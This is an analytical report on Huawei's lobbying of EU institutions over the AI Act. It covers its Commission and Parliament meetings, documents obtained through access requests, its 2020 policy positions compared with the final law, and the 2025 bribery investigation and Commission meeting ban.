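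The declared amounts can contain large errors, which the two groups tried to remove. For the 2026 table, they excluded 16 of the 189 companies and associations that had declared at least €1 million, because the amounts seemed implausibly high. After the 2025 table, they complained to the register's Secretariat about suspicious entries. The Secretariat found that nine companies and associations had substantially under-reported their spending, and the complaint led to changes totalling €47.7 million.

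The groups regard under-reporting as the more serious problem, but only €2.45 million of those changes were additions, and the rest were reductions and deleted entries. Under-reporting may be harder to spot, since outsiders can tell more easily when a tiny company claims millions than when a large one leaves something out. Neither briefing includes Huawei among the suspected cases it describes, although the groups list further cases in separate data sheets.

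The companies' views are largely missing from this debate. Heise online quoted no response from Huawei to the 2024 study. Euronews, which published Kroet's article, asked only Meta, Microsoft and Apple to comment on the 2025 figures.

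## Huawei's Commission meetings and its positions on AI rules

Huawei had more than 70 published high-level meetings with the Commission between late 2014 and 2022, but only one in 2022, when the Council and the Parliament were working on the AI Act. Dovgalyuk gives 76 meetings in her text and 73 in her overview of the companies. Her breakdown by subject adds up to 72, which agrees with her total of 133 meetings for all nine Chinese companies.

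| Subject, as Dovgalyuk classified it | Huawei's meetings |
|---|---|
| Company matters | 24 |
| Telecoms, including 5G, connected devices and AI | 14 |
| Digital Single Market | 9 |
| EU–China relations | 6 |
| Society and innovation | 5 |
| Privacy and security | 3 |
| Transport and connectivity | 3 |
| Justice | 2 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, green economy, sanctions, taxation, values and transparency, unclassified | 1 each |

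In the meetings on company matters, Huawei invited a commissioner to its facilities in Germany, introduced new staff, and talked about its difficulties and business plans. These meetings could still serve a political purpose. A Brussels-based expert told Dovgalyuk that Chinese technology companies were often trying to reduce officials' sense of risk rather than change a particular clause. Most of the nine meetings on the Digital Single Market, the EU's 2015 strategy for online trade, took place before the AI White Paper.

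Dovgalyuk put AI in the same category as 5G, so her figures don't show how many meetings dealt with AI. Even if all 14 telecoms meetings had been about AI, they would make up less than a fifth of the total. AI may also have come up in meetings with broader titles.

Huawei's meetings became less frequent in 2018, recovered for a time and then fell to one in 2022, with few in the first part of 2023. Kergueno counted 42 by May 2019. If he and Dovgalyuk counted the same way, Huawei had about 30 more by the end of 2021, or roughly one a month. That is slightly more than in the preceding years, so Huawei kept its access to senior officials while the Commission was preparing the AI Act and the 5G dispute was getting worse. The later decline seems to have lasted, since Table.Media's *Corruption allegations* (2025) puts the total number of meetings with commissioners or their cabinets at more than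 70 by the end of 2024.

Huawei also used channels that do not appear in the list of meetings. Dovgalyuk found that the company had contributed to nine public consultations and six roadmaps (early outlines of planned EU measures) since 2018, on subjects including AI, energy and education. From 2019 it belonged to a Commission expert group on intelligent transport systems.

Two members of the Parliament met Huawei about AI in February 2022, according to The European Conservative's *Meetings Between MEPs and a Chinese Tech Giant Raise the Spectre*. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, discussed AI in connection with the Parliament's special committee on the subject. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, discussed the AI Act at the Mobile World Congress, a trade fair in Barcelona. Benifei was one of the Act's two rapporteurs, so his meeting is the most direct known contact between Huawei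 and someone negotiating the law.

The outlet, which has a strong editorial line, counted at least 25 meetings between Huawei and members from 2020 to 2023 and treated them as suspicious. But rapporteurs routinely meet companies their law will affect, and the entry does not record what Huawei asked Benifei for. Most of the other meetings the outlet listed were about different subjects, such as cybersecurity, the circular economy and data-sharing rules.

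### What document requests revealed

Researchers and journalists have used the EU's access-to-documents rules to obtain records of further contacts. Brown obtained minutes or reports of nine meetings in 2021 and one in March 2022 (*Commission interactions with Huawei 2021-2022*, 2022). On 6 and 11 May 2021, within three weeks of the AI Act proposal, Huawei met DG GROW, the Commission's department for the internal market and industry. On 29 June, DG GROW met a delegation from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE that included Huawei.

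The file names do not give the subjects. AI would have been a natural topic, because DG GROW is responsible for much of the EU's product safety law, on which the Commission modelled the AI Act, but Huawei also had other business with the department. The subject of DG GROW's meeting with Huawei on 23 January 2020, whose minutes Bermingham (2021) obtained, is also uncertain. The meeting took place a month before the AI White Paper, but also in the month when the EU agreed its 5G toolbox.

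Where the subject of a contact is clear, it is often 5G. On 11 September 2020, ahead of a meeting, Huawei sent a letter, *draft security laws in Romania and Poland*, to Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy. The company objected to two national bills that it said aimed to exclude it because of its country of origin. It copied in the heads of DG GROW and of the digital department, which was then preparing the AI Act. Huawei could reach the most senior officials responsible for AI, but it used this letter to raise network security.

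Alexander Fanta, a journalist at Follow the Money, ran into more resistance when he asked about Thierry Breton, who was the internal market commissioner during the AI Act negotiations. In October 2024, he requested documents on a meeting between Breton and Huawei on 3 December 2020. The Commission sent him a report of a meeting with Huawei's chief executive on 24 November 2020 instead. Fanta could not find that meeting in the published list and asked why it was missing. (His appeal once gives the year as 2024, but this is a slip, since the report's file name has 2020.)

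The two dates may refer to two meetings, one of them unpublished, or to one meeting recorded under the wrong date. If Breton or his cabinet attended a meeting on 24 November, the Commission should have published it, even if it took place by video. The file name does not show who represented the Commission.

The Commission also blacked out parts of its briefing notes and refused to release nine other documents. It argued that the notes could be "misinterpreted and misused" and that the correspondence contained sensitive business information. Fanta objected that embarrassing behaviour was not a business secret. The Commission decided his appeal on 28 October 2025, more than a year after his request, and attached eleven annexes, so it may have released some of what it had first withheld.

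In *Breton* (2023), Stolton, a Politico journalist, requested correspondence with Huawei's rotating chairman, Ken Hu. The Commission closed the request because Stolton had not replied when it asked him to clarify what he wanted.

Fanta suspected that some of the withheld papers concerned a phone call. According to The European Conservative's *Huawei’s Chief EU Parliament Lobbyist Arrested*, a senior Huawei lobbyist rang Breton's private number by mistake after a meeting and shouted at him. Hu apologised in an email, and the Commission severely restricted its contacts with the company. The outlet dates the incident to 2021, so it could help explain why Huawei had only one high-level meeting in 2022.

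The documents Brown obtained only partly fit this explanation. Huawei met members of several cabinets between June and October 2021, so either the restrictions came late in the year or the cabinets applied them unevenly. One cabinet, abbreviated "VST" in the files and probably Vestager's, turned down a request in September 2021 but accepted another in December. It met Huawei on 16 March 2022, which may be the one meeting Dovgalyuk counted for that year.

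On 27 June 2023, twelve days after the Commission had called Huawei a high-risk 5G supplier, the company still met with cabinet members Stina Soewarta and Alejandro Cainzos. Fanta (2024) obtained the minutes in *Meeting with Huawei on 27-06-2023*. They mention a written statement that Huawei had posted on Twitter. The timing suggests the meeting was about 5G rather than AI, but the released file names don't show which.

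### What Huawei asked for in 2020

Abraham Liu, Huawei's representative in Brussels, welcomed the Commission's digital strategy on the day it appeared in February 2020. He said the strategy was in line with the company's aims and that Huawei's European research could contribute to it, according to EU Reporter's *#Huawei research operations in Europe can support key EU objectives*. The company then responded to the public consultation on the AI White Paper, which closed on 14 June 2020 and drew more than 1,250 contributions.

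Angeliki Dedopoulou, then a senior manager in Huawei's EU public affairs team, summarised that response in the autumn in *AI in the EU*, a paid advertising feature in the Irish Times. The article is therefore a good guide to what Huawei wanted the public to know about its position, though the submission itself may have contained more. She mainly argued that the rules should protect citizens without holding back innovation.

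Huawei wanted the law to define AI by its application and to judge risk by a system's intended use and effects. Under this approach, image recognition software that sorts parts in a factory would face lighter rules than the same software used to identify people in the street. The Commission's April 2021 proposal tied its strictest rules to intended use but defined AI by technique, with a list that included machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical approaches. The final Act dropped the list and defines an AI system mainly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. This definition is still based on how a system works rather than on its application, as Huawei had wanted.

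Huawei's call for clear rules on high-risk uses was easier to meet, because the Commission had already suggested them in the White Paper. Dedopoulou acknowledged this, but described the Commission's test as a high-risk sector or a high-risk use, when the White Paper generally required both. The 2021 proposal replaced this test with a list of uses. Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment (2021) summarised the strict rules as covering uses that could cause significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission also proposed to ban some practices, such as social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour. The final Act kept this structure.

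Dedopoulou also argued that companies should be able to assess their own systems, using detailed checklists, because this would reduce the cost of the initial risk assessment. A company must first decide whether its system is high-risk and, if it is, show that the system meets the requirements. The proposal let providers check their own compliance for most of the listed uses, but gave them little say over whether a listed system was high-risk. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a company can conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, provided that it documents its reasons and registers the system, unless the system profiles people. The final text probably moved closest to Huawei's request on this point.

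Huawei recommended that consumer groups, academics, member states and businesses jointly decide which AI systems count as high-risk, and Dedopoulou named an existing technical committee on high-risk systems that could do this. Alongside the committee, a voluntary labelling scheme would let companies show customers that their AI met certain standards even when the law did not require it. The Commission instead kept the power to change the list of high-risk systems itself, and under the final Act outside groups only advise it. Voluntary codes of conduct replaced the proposed labels, which the White Paper had also suggested.

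Huawei considered existing liability law sufficient for AI uses outside the high-risk category, even for new technology. Under fault-based liability, an injured person must show that somebody was careless, while contractual liability depends on what the parties agreed. Dedopoulou wrote that extra regulation would be burdensome and discourage companies from adopting AI.

The AI Act does not set rules on who pays for damage, so most of this argument was over other legislation. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case, but it abandoned the plan in 2025. The EU's 2024 law on defective products, however, made software makers, including AI developers, liable without proof of fault. The AI Act also covers some uses that are not high-risk. For example, companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.

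The resemblance between some of Huawei's requests and the law is weak evidence of influence. The Commission had favoured a risk-based law before Huawei replied to the consultation, and many other companies wanted the same thing. Self-assessment was already normal in EU product law. The evidence would be stronger if the Commission had adopted Huawei's more specific ideas, but it did not adopt the committee or the definition that Huawei proposed.

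Dedopoulou also wrote her article about two years before general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, became a major issue in the negotiations. The article therefore does not show what Huawei wanted from the rules for these models.

### The position of Huawei's trade association

DIGITALEUROPE (2021) published its initial view of the proposed Act on 10 August 2021, six weeks after its delegation, which included Huawei, met DG GROW. Huawei was one of many members, so the paper shows what the industry could agree on. We cannot tell from it which points Huawei supported or cared about.

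The association backed the focus on high-risk uses but called the definition of AI too broad because it covered basic statistical and search methods. It suggested limiting the definition to techniques that might pose a high risk. Huawei's earlier request had a similar aim but focused on the application rather than the technique.

DIGITALEUROPE also wanted to narrow the entry for critical infrastructure, which it feared could cover office management software. Negotiators later extended that entry to critical digital infrastructure, bringing it closer to Huawei's business.

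Several of DIGITALEUROPE's other requests would have reduced the burden on companies that build AI systems. The proposal placed most of the duties on these companies, but DIGITALEUROPE argued that the businesses using a system often had more control over its data and purpose. It wanted the parties to be able to divide responsibilities by contract. It also asked for more time to comply and for authorities to demand source code only as a last resort.

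The association said that companies could hardly ever meet the proposed requirement that datasets be relevant, representative, complete and free of errors. It argued that whether data is representative depends on where a customer uses the system, and that developers sometimes deliberately train on faulty data to make a system more robust.

A month later, in an interview with AI4EU (2021), an EU-funded AI platform, Huawei said that those who research, develop and sell AI should reduce bias by using representative datasets, checking the outputs and employing diverse teams. It did not say in that answer whether it supported the wording in the proposal. The answer is compatible with Huawei's earlier statement, because a company can accept a goal and still oppose a strict legal duty to achieve it. But the two statements show that general remarks about responsible AI are a poor guide to a company's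 lobbying position.

### The bribery investigation and the meeting ban

An investigation into suspected bribery in the European Parliament became public on 13 March 2025, when more than 100 police officers took part in operations in Belgium and Portugal, according to The European Conservative. Belgian investigators suspect that between 2021 and 2025 Huawei's lobbyists gave members meals, trips and football tickets, and made payments through shell companies. Prosecutors had charged eight people by late April, according to Report's *European Commission blacklists lobby groups tied to Huawei* (2025), citing Politico. The charges, which remain unproven, include corruption, money laundering and membership of a criminal organisation.

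Aliyeva (2025), in *EC blacklist organizations associated with Huawei*, reported that the case centred on a February 2021 letter about 5G. Eight members signed the letter, which complained of "technological racism" against Chinese companies. The European Conservative reported that investigators believe a Huawei lobbyist wrote it and offered up to €25,500 for signatures. The letter came two months before the Commission proposed the AI Act and concerned a different dispute.

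Police reportedly also recorded the same lobbyist saying that "amendments were being paid for", an allegation that could matter more for legislation. Parliament changes bills mainly through amendments, and it was working on the AI Act for part of the period under investigation. But the report names no law or amendment. The outlet's separate article on members' meetings mentions both AI legislation and the corruption allegations, but gives no evidence of a payment connected with that legislation. Aliyeva does not link the case to the AI Act either.

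Huawei said it had dismissed the employees involved and was cooperating openly with the authorities. The European Conservative also reported that ten former employees claimed the company's Brussels management had received repeated reports about the lobbyist's conduct. If that is true, people who did not deal with members directly may also have known about it.

The Commission barred its staff from meeting Huawei within days of the police operation. On 24 April 2025, it extended the ban to lobby groups and trade associations "that represent Huawei's interests and/or speak on its behalf". Commission spokesman Olof Gill said the same day that Huawei's representatives were also barred from Commission buildings, according to Agence Europe's *Huawei representatives denied access to European Commission* (2025).

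The reach of the extension is less clear. On a strict reading, it could cover DIGITALEUROPE whenever the association defends a position that Huawei shares, although an association with many members does not necessarily speak for any one of them. The ban came more than seven months after the AI Act entered into force, too late to affect the negotiations. But most of the Act's duties did not yet apply, and companies still had reason to discuss with the Commission how it would interpret them.

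Belgian authorities also asked the Parliament to lift the immunity of five members, and the Parliament voted on immunity in the case on 16 June 2026. Such a vote determines whether prosecutors can proceed against a member and leaves guilt to the courts.
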